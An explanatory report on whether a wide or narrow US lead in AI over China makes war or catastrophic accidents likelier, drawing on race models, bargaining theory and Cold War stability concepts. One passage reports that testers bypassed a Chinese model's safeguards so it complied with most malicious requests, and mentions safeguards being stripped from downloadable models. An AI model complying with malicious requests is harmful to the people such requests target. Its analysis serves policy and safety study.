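# How the Size of a Perceived AI Lead Affects Crisis and Arms-Race Stability

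## What an AI lead is and the two kinds of stability it can upset

The United States and China are competing to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI), and the size of the gap between them may affect how dangerous the competition becomes. If they are close, each may feel it has no time for careful testing. If one is far ahead, the other may fear that it will soon be unable to resist its rival, and may turn to sabotage or force while they could still work. Analysts disagree about which danger is greater, and so about whether a modest American lead over China makes a war or a catastrophic accident more or less likely. Much of the debate concerns two possible future kinds of AI. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a loose term for AI that can do a broad range of important tasks at least as well as people, and superintelligence would far surpass people.

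### Ways to count a lead

An AI lead is how far one state's AI is ahead of another's. Time is the most convenient measure. If an American company builds a system in March and a Chinese company first matches it in September, the American lead in March was six months.

The capability gap represented by a lead of a given number of months depends on the pace of progress. Suppose the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles every four months. With an eight-month lead, the leader's systems can handle tasks four times as long as its rival's can. If the doubling takes a year, the same lead amounts to a factor of only about 1.6. Analysts can instead compare capability directly, through scores on common tests, although a gap in scores is hard to translate into power. They can also compare computing power, meaning the number and quality of the chips each side has, which is a better guide to what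 a country can build next than to what it has now.

Military use is different again, since a state can trail in research and still be quicker to adopt AI in its armed forces. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, a set of essays from the research organization RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, Karl Mueller suggests that China might choose to be a "fast follower", letting the Americans reach AGI first and counting on making better use of it. A government with that plan would not be much alarmed by a gap of several months between the best models. There may also be no single gap to measure. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, expects very advanced AI to arrive in some fields well before others, so that neither country would be ahead in everything. Months are still the most convenient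 common unit, so from here on "lead" means months of progress unless another unit is given.

Governments act on the perceived lead, meaning the lead they believe exists, because they cannot observe the real one directly. Washington and Beijing may hold different beliefs, and both may be wrong. If the real American lead were six months, but Washington believed it was two months and Beijing believed it was eighteen, American developers would hurry as though the race were almost level, while Chinese leaders would worry as though they had nearly lost. Mueller argues that what decision-makers believe and expect about progress toward AGI matters more for deterrence and stability than the actual rate of progress. Mazarr considers perceptions "at least as important as reality". He says that American officials and AI executives assume they are ahead, while most reports suggest that Chinese experts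 see a gradual contest and do not expect to reach a point of profound disadvantage soon. If that is right, a lead that Washington considers large may not yet frighten anyone in Beijing.

### Two kinds of stability

The terms for these dangers come from the nuclear standoff between the United States and the Soviet Union. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1958) asked whether two rational opponents could be drawn toward war by their own expectations. If one side fears an attack, the other knows that this fear might lead the first side to strike, so it has a reason to strike first. The first side can work this out too. Each round of this reasoning makes an attack look more probable, and a small initial fear may grow into a large one even though neither side wanted a war.

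Crisis stability is the condition in which neither side gains by striking first when tension is high. According to Acton's *Reclaiming Strategic Stability* (2013), Soviet war plans in the 1960s relied entirely on striking before an American attack, not least because Moscow was convinced that the Americans planned to do the same. Early American plans did rely heavily on striking first. In a bad enough crisis, either side might therefore have judged waiting to be riskier than attacking. Acton nevertheless thinks that crisis stability was generally strong enough during the Cold War for the fear of nuclear war to restrain both sides.

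Arms-race stability concerns the slower process of building weapons. Cold War strategists asked whether either superpower had a reason to enlarge its arsenal. For AI, arms-race stability means that neither side has a strong incentive to speed up development or take more risk in it because of the other. The Soviet build-up of the 1960s shows how this stability can fail. Until 1962, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had been content with a small force of long-range nuclear weapons. Early that year, he learned that the United States had examined a plan for a first strike during the previous summer's crisis over Berlin. Acton thinks this helped to prompt both Khrushchev's decision to put missiles in Cuba and a major build-up of long-range forces. Khrushchev was reacting both to the American advantage and to what he thought the Americans were willing to do with it.

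Acton regards crisis stability and arms-race stability as the same thing on different timescales. A state that fears a first strike can launch its weapons within minutes, put its forces on alert within hours, or build more missiles over years. He also defines both narrowly, to cover only what a state does out of fear that its opponent will use nuclear weapons first. Writers on AI usually use "stability" more broadly, to mean the absence of conflict between states. The definitions in this report are also broad and include cyberattacks and sabotage.

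A policy that helps with one kind of stability can damage the other. An agreement to limit the number of missiles, for example, slows the arms race but can make a crisis less stable. *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization* (Schelling, 1960) points out that arms control aimed at preventing surprise attack need not involve disarmament, and might mean making each side's retaliatory weapons more secure. Schelling's *The strategy of conflict* (1980, first published in 1960) illustrates the point with numbers. In its example, a country can deter an attack only if about 100 of its missiles would survive, and each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying its target.

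- If the defender has 200 missiles, the attacker must destroy half of them. One shot at each will do it, so it needs about 200.
- If the defender has 400, the attacker must destroy three-quarters. That takes two shots at each, or about 800.
- If the defender has 800, the attacker must destroy seven-eighths. That takes three shots at each, or about 2,400.

If both countries are capped at 200 missiles, an attacker that fires everything leaves its victim with about 100, which is about the minimum that deterrence requires. If the cap is 800 each, the same all-out attack leaves about 400. The tighter cap is better for arms-race stability but worse for crisis stability.

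Arms limits can fail even to slow an arms race. After the treaties of 1972 capped certain American and Soviet weapons, both countries spent their money on better ones, including more accurate and stealthier missiles. The 2026 essay *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* calls this second race far more expensive and arguably more destabilizing. It also questions how much historical support the theory ever had. Surprise attacks without a prior political quarrel are very rare, it argues, and the fierce naval race between Britain and France in the mid-nineteenth century did not end in war. Acton replies to such critics that nobody claimed weapons alone cause wars, only that once relations are already severely strained, it is much better if neither side feels it has to go first.

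An AI lead could produce a similar conflict between aims. A longer American lead might improve arms-race stability by easing the pressure to hurry, but it might also give China more reason to strike at American AI before it is too late.

### Prevention and preemption

Such an attack would be preventive rather than preemptive. RAND's *Striking First* (2006) separates the two by motive. A state preempts when it believes its adversary is about to attack and that it is better to strike first than second. The standard case is Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967, at the start of the Six-Day War. A state acts preventively when the threat is more distant but it would rather fight sooner than later, usually because it expects the balance of power to move against it. Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor in 1981 is an example. International law accepts truly preemptive attacks as self-defense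 but usually not preventive ones.

For AI, preventive action means using sabotage, cyberattack or force now to stop a rival from becoming too strong later. Mueller's list of possible targets includes data centers, chip factories, power supplies, AI models and the people who build them. The trailing side is the more obvious attacker, but he notes that a leader might also attack to keep its advantage. In RAND's account, the choice depends on how certain it is that the enemy will strike if left alone and how much better off the attacker would be for having moved first. Politics can still override a military advantage. In October 1973, Israel saw considerable benefit in striking Egypt first but held back because of the political damage it expected.

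In practice, prevention can turn into preemption, and a worry about who will be stronger in two years can become a crisis in Schelling's sense. If the leader believes its rival is about to sabotage its data centers, it has a reason to attack the saboteurs first, and the rival has a reason to expect this.

### Safety, enmity and decisive advantage

Arguments about the race also depend on a trade-off between safety and speed. Precautions such as testing a system for dangerous behavior or securing it against theft take time and staff that could have gone into making it more capable. A developer with a six-month lead can spend four months on precautions and still finish first, but one with a two-month lead can do so only if its rival is equally careful. The policy researcher Miles Brundage, in his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that fierce competition gives both companies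 and countries an incentive to cut corners, and that this is already visible among companies. In the same collection, Sarah Kreps takes nearly the opposite view of speed. She sees a greater danger in a long, unclear period before AGI arrives, in which states misjudge one another, and argues that a faster and more open race might shorten it.

Formal models of the race reduce caution to a safety level, the share of possible precautions that a developer takes, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). They also include enmity, which measures how bad a rival's victory is for the loser, from 0 (no loss) to 1 (as bad as a shared disaster, such as an AI system that escapes everyone's control).

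A small calculation shows why enmity matters even when the size of the lead stays the same. Suppose a state values its own safe victory at 1, a shared disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 minus its enmity toward that rival. If rushing gives the state a 60 percent chance of a safe victory and a 40 percent chance of disaster, rushing is worth 0.6. With enmity at 0.3, the rival's safe victory is worth 0.7, so the state does better to let the rival win. With enmity at 0.8, the rival's safe victory is worth only 0.2, so the state does better to rush.

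How much a state minds losing depends on what it thinks the winner will be able to do. A decisive advantage is a margin of power large enough to impose one's will on a rival that resists. Mueller sorts people's hopes for AGI into four kinds: offensive weapons that nobody can stop, defenses that work even against a large nuclear attack, explosive economic growth, and tools for manipulating an adversary's politics. The political scientist James Fearon, also in Kreps and colleagues, doubts that AGI would give anyone this kind of power over a state with well-protected nuclear forces. He argues that nobody could rehearse a disarming strike under real conditions, and that the defender could respond with decoys, hidden launchers and other ways to deliver a bomb. Mazarr is also skeptical, because if progress comes in many small steps, no single moment will offer the chance to dominate.

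These seem like strong objections, at least between nuclear powers. But a government that believes a rival is close to a decisive advantage may act on that belief even if it is mistaken. The length of a lead also does not by itself determine whether it is decisive. A year's lead might confer very little if the technology spreads slowly through armies and economies, while a few weeks might matter a great deal if AI systems began to improve themselves quickly.

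### A working scale and four views

This reference uses its own rough scale, in which a lead of up to about three months is narrow, one of about three to twelve months is moderate, and one of more than a year is wide. Formal models measure the gap in abstract units of capability that have no fixed equivalent in months, so matching a model's result to a band on this scale requires judgment. Estimates of the actual American lead vary with the method.

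Four views of the question recur in the debate. The table gives each in its simplest form.

| View | Narrow lead | Moderate lead | Wide lead | Stability in mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A wider lead is safer | Most dangerous: no time for precautions | Safer: some time to spare | Safest, if the leader uses the time | Arms-race |
| A wide lead invites attack | Least reason to attack | Tolerable while the trailing side expects to catch up | Most dangerous: the trailing side may act before it is too late | Crisis |
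| A middling lead is worst | Less dangerous | Most dangerous: the trailing side is far enough behind to gamble and near enough to hope | Less dangerous: little hope of winning | Arms-race above all |
| Stakes and intentions matter more | Depends on enmity and stakes | Depends on enmity and stakes | Depends on enmity and stakes | Both |

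## The case that a wider lead is safer because it leaves room for caution

People who think a wider lead is safer argue that it gives the leader more time to take precautions. The best-known advocates of this view conclude that the United States should try to get further ahead of China.

### The lead as a safety margin

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this argument in June 2024 in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected AI systems to take over AI research and improve so quickly that they might go from roughly human-level to much stronger within a few months. During that period, developers might have to delay for perhaps six months or move much of their computing power to safety research. A country with a two-year lead could use part of it to do so, but he thought a country with a two-month lead would have no time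 to spare and would almost certainly race on for fear of its rival.

Aschenbrenner had little hope for a treaty between near-equals. If being months behind could mean being behind forever, each government would be tempted to cheat and would expect the other to cheat too. He wanted the United States to get well ahead and then offer China a deal once it was clear who would win. China would get a promise of noninterference and a share of the peaceful benefits, and in return would accept rules on safety and on the spread of dangerous technology.

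The AI company Anthropic made a similar case in May 2026. Its *2028* (2026) puts American systems at least several months ahead of Chinese ones. It argues that tighter chip export controls, combined with action against distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs), could extend that lead to 12 to 24 months by 2028, turning a moderate lead into a wide one.

The paper is mostly about keeping an authoritarian government from dominating AI, but it also argues that a longer lead would be safer. In a close race, companies would feel more pressure to release models without prudent testing, and governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. A longer lead would give democracies "breathing room" to set rules. Anthropic also believes that safety talks with China are most likely to succeed when the American lead is large. The company has a commercial interest in policies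 that widen the lead, since they would hold back its Chinese competitors.

An AI lead has already given cyber defenders time to fix software flaws. In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected partners early access to Mythos Preview, a model that can find and combine such flaws without human help. The makers of the Firefox browser then fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. If a Chinese company had built such a model first, attackers might have had that time to exploit the flaws.

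A more recent version of the argument is based on a lead in computing power. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for "pacing the frontier", meaning slower progress in capabilities so that safety research can catch up. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) responds to the worry that this would let China catch up by arguing that America's roughly ninefold advantage in AI computing power matters much more than a few months of research progress. As AI does more of the research, having more computing power increasingly means faster progress, so a country with far more of it could slow down now and still widen its lead later.

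### The *Racing to the Precipice* model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) presents the standard formal model of this trade-off. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, c minus s, wins, so more safety means less speed. The winner's system works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

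As in the earlier example of enmity, a safe victory is worth 1, a disaster 0 and a rival's safe victory 1 − e, where e is enmity. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) gives the resulting average payoffs. The winner can expect s, the probability that its victory is safe, and a loser can expect (1 − e)s. Losers therefore also want the winner to be careful, unless enmity is at its maximum of 1.

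Suppose two teams know each other's capability. The leader is ahead by 0.1, enmity is 0.5, and the leader starts with a safety level of 0.6. If the runner-up accepts defeat, it can expect 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.3. If it cuts its own safety to just under 0.5, it wins and can expect almost 0.5, so it makes the cut. The leader then lowers its safety slightly to get back in front, the runner-up cuts again, and both safety levels keep falling.

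The teams stop cutting safety when the leader's safety reaches 0.2. To win, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety below 0.1, and winning would then be worth less to it than accepting defeat, which is worth 0.1 (half of 0.2). The leader therefore wins, with an 80 percent chance of disaster.

The general result follows in the same way. Winning requires the runner-up to drop to s − D, and losing is worth (1 − e)s. It stops caring which happens when

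s − D = (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s = D/e.

If D is smaller than e, the leader takes a share D/e of all possible precautions, because the runner-up would undercut it at any higher safety level. The chance of disaster is then 1 − D/e. If D is at least as large as e, the leader takes all possible precautions.

| Lead (D) | Chance of disaster, enmity 1 | Chance of disaster, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
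| 0.1 | 90% | 80% |
| 0.25 | 75% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

The leader wins in every row, so a longer lead lets it be more careful but doesn't improve its chance of winning.

A lead of 1 is exactly long enough to take every precaution, so leads can be roughly converted into months. The lead needed for complete safety is the enmity multiplied by the delay from full precautions. If full precautions would delay a project by a year, a three-month lead counts as 0.25, and the chance of disaster is 75 percent at an enmity of 1. Complete safety would take a lead of twelve months at that enmity, or six months at an enmity of 0.5. If full precautions caused a delay of only three months, a three-month lead would be enough even between the bitterest rivals. Quicker precautions can therefore reduce the risk as much as a longer lead.

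Aschenbrenner claims that the difference between a two-month lead and a two-year lead could "make all the difference." The model supports this if precautions take about six months. With that delay and an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster would be 67 percent with a two-month lead and zero with a two-year lead.

Armstrong and colleagues also average the risk over all possible leads by drawing each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum. With two teams and an enmity of 1, the average chance of disaster is 67 percent if the maximum is 1 and about 23 percent if it is 4, because the leader tends to be further ahead when capabilities vary more. Adding teams raises the risk because the top two are likely to be closer together. With five teams and a maximum of 1, the average chance of disaster is 83 percent. These results all assume that teams know one another's capabilities, and the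 risk changes when they do not.

The United States is not one team, which complicates the policy argument. In the model, the leader's caution depends on the gap between the top two developers, wherever they are. In Anthropic's favorable scenario for 2028, the few companies leading the field are all American. Setting China back two years would not give any of them a lead over the others. It could help if it made Washington more willing to impose the same precautions on all of them, but whether it would is a political question outside the model.

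### Changing the assumptions

The percentages in the table are not forecasts, partly because the model assumes that a team with no precautions is certain to cause a disaster, which is much more pessimistic than most experts are. Suppose instead that skipping every precaution meant a 15 percent chance of disaster. The runner-up would then have little to fear from doing so, and unless its enmity were very low, it would skip all of them. The leader could still take precautions equal to its lead without falling behind, because its rival's safety cannot fall below zero. A lead of 0.5 would reduce the risk from 15 percent to 7.5 percent. A wider lead therefore still helps when the danger is milder, but at an enmity of 0.5 the same lead no longer eliminates the risk, because the runner-up is less afraid of a disaster.

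A second simplification is that even the smallest lead guarantees victory. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) instead make the probability of winning rise smoothly with the lead. In their model, two states each choose to race or to pause. A state that races gains 0.15 in speed over one that pauses, but if it wins, there is a 15 percent chance of catastrophe, a figure they base on surveys of AI researchers. They also allow a catastrophe to be much worse than losing. Its harm, C, is measured relative to the benefit of a safe victory, so C = 2 means that a catastrophe does twice as much harm as a safe victory does good.

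The table below applies their formulas to a winner-takes-all contest with C = 2 and the lower of their two levels of technological uncertainty.

| Lead | Leader | Trailing side | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Pauses if it trusts its rival to, otherwise races | The same | 0 or 15% |
| 0.1 | Races | Races | 15% |
| 0.2 | Pauses | Races | 5.7% |
| 0.3 | Pauses | Races | 2.7% |
| 0.5 | Pauses | Races | 0.4% |

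Once the lead is big enough, the leader pauses whatever its rival does, as advocates of a wide lead hope. The remaining danger comes from the trailing side, which keeps racing because a risky victory is the only kind it has a real chance of achieving. Even with a lead of 0.2, which is more than it can gain by racing, a leader that pauses has a 38 percent chance of losing. Roussel and colleagues call this situation "Subversion".

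The top row is a problem for this view. Two equal states that trust each other can both pause and bring the risk to zero, but a small lead can prevent this. Evenly matched states will join a mutual pause if C is above about 1.6. With a lead of 0.2, the trailing side will join only if C is above about 3.6. A mutual pause would preserve its disadvantage, so it must fear a catastrophe much more before it agrees.

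This counts against the claim that a large American lead would help safety talks with China, at least if only the lead changes. But Aschenbrenner also proposed sharing the benefits, which makes a great difference in this model. If the loser of a safe race is guaranteed half the value of winning, the trailing side's threshold at a lead of 0.2 falls to about 1.3, and with C = 2 both states pause. Bova and colleagues find something similar for companies in the original model. If every company pledges half its winnings to causes that all of them value as highly as their own profits, this effectively halves enmity and therefore the lead needed for complete safety.

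The harder problem is making such a promise believable, because nobody could force America to keep a deal it offered once it was sure to win. Chinese commentators are already suspicious of American proposals to slow down while staying ahead. In *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, an article in the state-run *Global Times*, Qi (2026) cites experts who see Amodei's call for a slowdown and his opponents' refusal as two versions of the same effort to contain China. A newspaper's choice of experts is weak evidence of the Chinese government's views, but it does not suggest that a longer American lead would make Beijing more trusting.

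Armstrong and colleagues also assume that only the winner can cause a disaster. With a lead of 0.5 and an enmity of 1, the leader takes half of all precautions and the runner-up takes none. If the runner-up still finished its system and switched it on, disaster would be certain under the model's rule. The leader's caution is therefore enough only if the leader can stop the runner-up, or if the runner-up becomes more careful once the race is over.

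Anthropic's own evidence suggests that this matters. As of 2025, only 3 of 13 top Chinese AI companies had published any safety evaluations. A US government testing center found that one model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for bypassing safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models. Chinese companies also often release models that anyone can download and strip of their safeguards. A system a year behind the best one can still be dangerous, so an American lead would mostly delay this kind of harm and give defenders time to prepare.

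### Whether a distant rival gives up

The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose their safety levels once, whereas real competitors can watch each other for years and speed up, slow down or quit. Some recent models of AI races allow for this. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), for example, examines a pattern in which the leader races to a chosen distance beyond what is safe and then pauses until safety research or its rival catches up. Economists have studied long races since the early 1980s, with companies competing for a patent. Some of their results give another reason to think that a wide lead is calming, because a side that is far enough behind may stop trying.

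Vickers (1985), in *Patent Races and Market Structure*, compares a patent race to a footrace in which running is painful and running faster hurts more. A runner who starts far behind may decide that effort is futile. The leader then has no need to run particularly fast.

Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983) modeled a simple version in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*. Two companies race for a patent, and each must complete a fixed number of steps. In each period, a company can take no steps, one step, or two steps at more than twice the cost of one, and it sees its rival's move only after the period ends. If both finish in the same period, the company that has gone further gets the patent, and chance decides an exact tie.

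Suppose the patent is worth 100, one step costs 8 and two steps cost 20. If the companies are level with one step to go, both take the double step, because neither can risk being beaten. If the leader needs one step and the follower needs two, the follower can catch up only if the leader takes a single step. The leader therefore randomizes, taking the double step 60 percent of the time. The follower gives up 76 percent of the time and otherwise takes the double step. If the follower needs three steps, it can't finish in time and drops out, so the leader takes a single step and finishes for 8 instead of 20.

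The same pattern holds earlier in the race. Companies that are level compete hard, while a company two or more steps behind quits. A follower stays in the race because it hopes to overtake the leader, which is possible in this model only because the leader learns of the follower's moves late. As that delay shrinks toward zero, even a tiny lead is enough to make the follower quit. For AI, secrecy, theft and distillation may all give the trailing side a way to overtake or at least catch up. This helps to explain why Aschenbrenner was so worried about the security of American laboratories, since a lead that a spy could quickly wipe out would not discourage a rival.

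Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, reached a similar conclusion with two players who take turns deciding how far to advance. The winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival. But the distance that makes a rival quit depends on how much each player values the prize, how patient it is and how efficiently it makes progress. A player that values the prize enough can be further from the finish and still drive the other out. Vickers also describes a race in which one player only wants to stop the other from winning, and finds that this motive gives that player some strategic advantage. A government that fears an American victory more than it wants a Chinese one might be in that position, and would be harder to discourage than a company.

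Adding luck weakens the result. In *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987), the leader works harder than the follower and both try harder as the gap narrows, but the follower does not quit as soon as it falls behind. *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation* (Doraszelski, 2003) reaches nearly the opposite result by assuming that past research improves a company's chances of making the discovery later. The leader can then relax because of what it already knows, and the follower eventually works harder than the leader. Competition is also not always fiercest when the two are level. Doraszelski points to the race to sequence the human genome, which the company Celera joined as the underdog in 1998. The publicly funded Human Genome Project responded by moving its target from 2005 to 2003, but Celera still completed a draft first, in 2000.

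Experiments offer more support for the claim that close races are intense than for the claim that distant rivals give up. *Racing with Uncertainty* (Zizzo, 2001), a laboratory test of the 1987 model, found that leaders did not invest more than followers who were only moderately behind, and that the race did not come to resemble a monopoly as the gap widened. *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (Kassab and Xie, 2025) found that tied players made the most effort on average.

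A follower may also gamble. *Hail Mary Pass* (2023) adds risky moves to a contest of this kind, and a follower that is not far behind stays in, hoping for a lucky break. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development.

States may also not behave like companies. A company that abandons a patent race saves its money and can work on something else. A government that had given up on being first would still want AI for its economy and armed forces, so it would keep building AI and stay in the race. Anthropic itself rejects the idea of a finish line and expects an ongoing contest for advantage. In such a contest the trailing side never loses for good, and a leader that uses six months of its lead for safety work may need to regain them. Patent-race models also assume that going slower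 saves money, not that it means taking more care, so they don't show whether a leader with time to spare would use it for precautions.

In all these models, the trailing side can try harder, take more risks or accept defeat, but it cannot attack. Aschenbrenner, however, wanted to offer China a deal partly to avoid last-ditch military attempts to sabotage Western projects, and he admitted in a footnote that there would be "a big incentive" to disable an enemy's computing clusters before the enemy pulled irreversibly ahead. Anthropic instead expects that an overwhelming American advantage would deter aggression.

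## The case that a wide lead is dangerous because the trailing side may act first

If the trailing side can attack as well as race, a long lead creates a danger that the models of caution leave out. If an American project were two years ahead of their own, Chinese leaders might conclude that they would never have a better chance to stop it. Political scientists have studied this kind of reasoning for decades, mostly as it applies to armies and economies, and have used models to explain how two governments that both want to avoid a fight can still end up in one.

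### Why the leader cannot simply buy off its rival

Fighting is wasteful, so there is usually a deal that would leave both sides better off. The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* gives the example of Strongland, a country with an 80 percent chance of beating its neighbor Weakville. If they split what they are disputing roughly 80–20, each gets about what it could expect from a war, without the losses of fighting one.

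Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gives two main reasons why such deals fail. One is that states have private knowledge of their own strength and resolve, and reasons to misrepresent it. The other is the commitment problem, in which a deal would suit both sides, but one will later have a reason to break it and no higher authority can enforce it.

Suppose the United States is about to become much stronger than China. It could promise to respect Chinese interests afterwards, and if China could rely on that promise, both countries would prefer that arrangement to a conflict. But a stronger America could demand more, and China would then have to give way or fight from a worse position. Foreseeing this, China may prefer to fight while it still has a reasonable chance of winning.

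Fearon assumes that the two governments agree about who is stronger, understand each other's motives and would both like to avoid the costs of war, so his argument doesn't depend on bad intentions or mistakes. The declining state may attack because it fears the terms it would have to accept later in peacetime, even if it doesn't expect to be invaded. An American pledge never to attack China would therefore not remove Beijing's motive to act first, since Beijing could still expect to lose one dispute after another. Fearon doubts that this reasoning can explain the First World War by itself, but he thinks it made German leaders much more willing to risk war.

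He also describes a way out, in which a rising state hands over some of the sources of its new strength, as European powers sometimes did when they let rivals make matching territorial gains. AI might seem well suited to this kind of compensation because chips are easier to hand over than provinces. In a later model, Fearon found that states can bargain peacefully even over sources of power, provided that each small concession changes the military odds only slightly. The export controls that Anthropic recommends do the opposite, because they lengthen the American lead and remove one of the few things Washington could offer to make it less alarming.

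How large must a shift in power be before fighting makes sense? Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives a simple answer. Let d be the share of everything at stake that a war would destroy, and let Δ be the fall in the declining side's chance of winning if it waits. If both sides care almost as much about the future as about the present, the declining side prefers to fight now when

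Δ(1 − d) > d.

If war would destroy a tenth of what is at stake, a fall of more than about 11 percentage points is enough. That threshold rises to 25 points if war would destroy a fifth, and to 50 points if it would destroy a third. If war would destroy half or more, no fall is large enough.

A nuclear war would presumably destroy far more than half, so in this model no government would knowingly start one to stop a rival's AI. The danger comes from attacks that the trailing side expects to bring it little harm, such as a cyberattack on a data center, and from the possibility that it is wrong.

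Powell also shows that the advantage of striking first works through the same mechanism. A state that passes up the chance to strike first gives that chance to its rival, and so suddenly loses power. If war would destroy a fifth of what is at stake, peace breaks down once striking first rather than second improves a side's chance of winning by more than 25 percentage points. AI could create both problems at once. A widening lead would give the trailing side a reason to act soon, and if each side's data centers were easy to disable by surprise, both would have a reason to act first.

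In all these cases, the shift in power must be rapid as well as large to give the trailing side a reason to act first. If power shifts slowly, the trailing side loses little by waiting another year, and the two sides can keep revising their bargain. A wide AI lead is therefore less dangerous in this way if it turns into power only gradually.

### A worked threshold for attacking

This report's own example simplifies Fearon's model. The present is worth 1 and the future, F, is worth 10. The leader can give the trailing side all of the present, but it cannot commit to sharing the future.

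If the trailing side acts now, it prevails with probability p1 and gets both the present and the future. Otherwise it gets nothing. Conflict costs it c in either case. If it waits, it keeps the present, and then either gives up the future or fights for it with a probability p2 of prevailing. Acting now pays when

p1(1 + F) − c > 1 + max(0, F × p2 − c).

The last term is the better of the two later choices: giving in, which is worth 0, or fighting.

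| Lead | Chance if it acts now (p1) | Chance if it waits (p2) | Acting now pays if conflict costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0.5 | 0.45 | Never |
| Wide | 0.5 | 0.1 | Less than 4.5 |
| Wider | 0.3 | 0.05 | Less than 2.3 |
| Very wide | 0.1 | 0 | Less than 0.1 |

In one example, a conflict lowers the trailing side's payoff by 3. With a narrow lead, acting now is worth 5.5 − 3, or 2.5. Waiting is also worth 2.5, because the trailing side keeps its present payoff and can still fight later with almost the same chance of success, so it gains nothing by hurrying. With a wide lead, acting is still worth 2.5, but waiting is worth only 1, because fighting later would lose more than it gained. With a very wide lead, acting is worth −1.9, and the trailing side does better to accept its position.

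The second row shows the commitment problem. If the leader could promise the trailing side 20 percent of the future, waiting would be worth 3 to the trailing side, and it would not attack. The leader would keep 8, much more than it could expect from a conflict it has an even chance of losing. But when the time came to keep the promise, the trailing side's best alternative would be a fight worth −2, so the leader would have no reason to give it anything.

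The formula combines two requirements. The trailing side's chance must fall by more than (1 − p1)/F, which is 5 percentage points when p1 is 0.5, and its chance now must be high enough to make attacking worthwhile. A longer lead makes the first requirement easier to meet, but it makes the second harder if it also weakens the trailing side's ability to attack today. The danger can therefore rise and then fall as the lead grows.

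The stakes matter as much as the odds. If the future were worth only twice the present, the trailing side would need to expect a fall of 25 points before it acted, and even then acting would be worthwhile only if the loss from conflict were less than 0.5. A government that sees AI as an important industry would tolerate a lead that might frighten a government that expects superintelligence to settle everything.

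The fall at the far end of the table is less certain than the rise. It assumes that the trailing side's ability to attack declines with its position in AI, but a country can be years behind in AI and still have skilled hackers, spies and missiles. A very wide lead is calming only if the leader's AI protects its data centers, or the trailing side believes it does. Even then, a saboteur who expected to escape blame might think the cost was below 0.1. The example also assumes both sides can see the lead.

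### How the case for racing becomes a case for attack

In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a Manhattan Project-style program to reach AGI first. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) responded by accepting the assumptions behind such proposals and asking what a rival would do if it accepted them too.

The case for the United States racing to build superintelligence depends largely on two assumptions. First, superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, even over a country with nuclear weapons. Second, governments are rational, understand what is at stake and put their own survival first. If either assumption is false, the United States has much less reason to race. If both are true, China must see an American project as a threat to its survival and has a strong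 reason to stop it before it succeeds.

An attack on the United States would be extremely dangerous for China, but Katzke and Futerman argue that because neither side would want a nuclear war, Beijing might bet that it could keep a cyberattack or a conventional strike limited. It would have to weigh the risk of escalation against permanent inferiority, which it would see as certain if it did not act. Having a non-nuclear option could increase the danger, because an attacker might think such a strike less likely to provoke full retaliation.

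They see only three ways for the United States to race without a serious risk of war:

- **China doesn't understand what superintelligence could do.** But then China wouldn't be racing either, and the main argument for an American race would disappear.
- **The United States hides its progress.** Katzke and Futerman think this unlikely to work, since a large project needs visible data centers, a lot of electricity and many researchers.
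- **China thinks it has a good enough chance of winning.** Then it need not risk an attack, but the race must be so close that neither side can spare resources for safety.

The third possibility directly challenges Aschenbrenner, who wanted the United States to have a long lead so that it could slow down. If Katzke and Futerman are right, a lead long enough to allow that caution would also give the trailing side a reason to attack.

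That conclusion is too strong as it stands. The lead needed for caution depends on how long precautions take, while the lead that provokes an attack depends on how quickly the trailing side's prospects are getting worse and what it would lose by attacking. These two leads need not be the same length. If precautions took four months and China would tolerate any lead under a year, the United States could take them without provoking an attack. China might also hold back because it feared retaliation or expected to catch up. Katzke and Futerman's argument is strongest against people who, like Aschenbrenner, expect superintelligence to be decisive and to arrive suddenly. Katzke and Futerman themselves say that the United States could seek a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence.

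Better security against Chinese espionage helps the United States keep its lead for longer but may make a crisis less stable. China has less reason to attack if it can keep pace by stealing American research, and it may turn to force if security prevents the theft. Strict security would probably also concentrate the work in fewer places, making it easier to destroy in a single attack.

Katzke and Futerman think governments can escape the trap because the race is what they call a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In their example, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than about 11 percent likely to do the same. They therefore believe even imperfect inspections could support an agreement.

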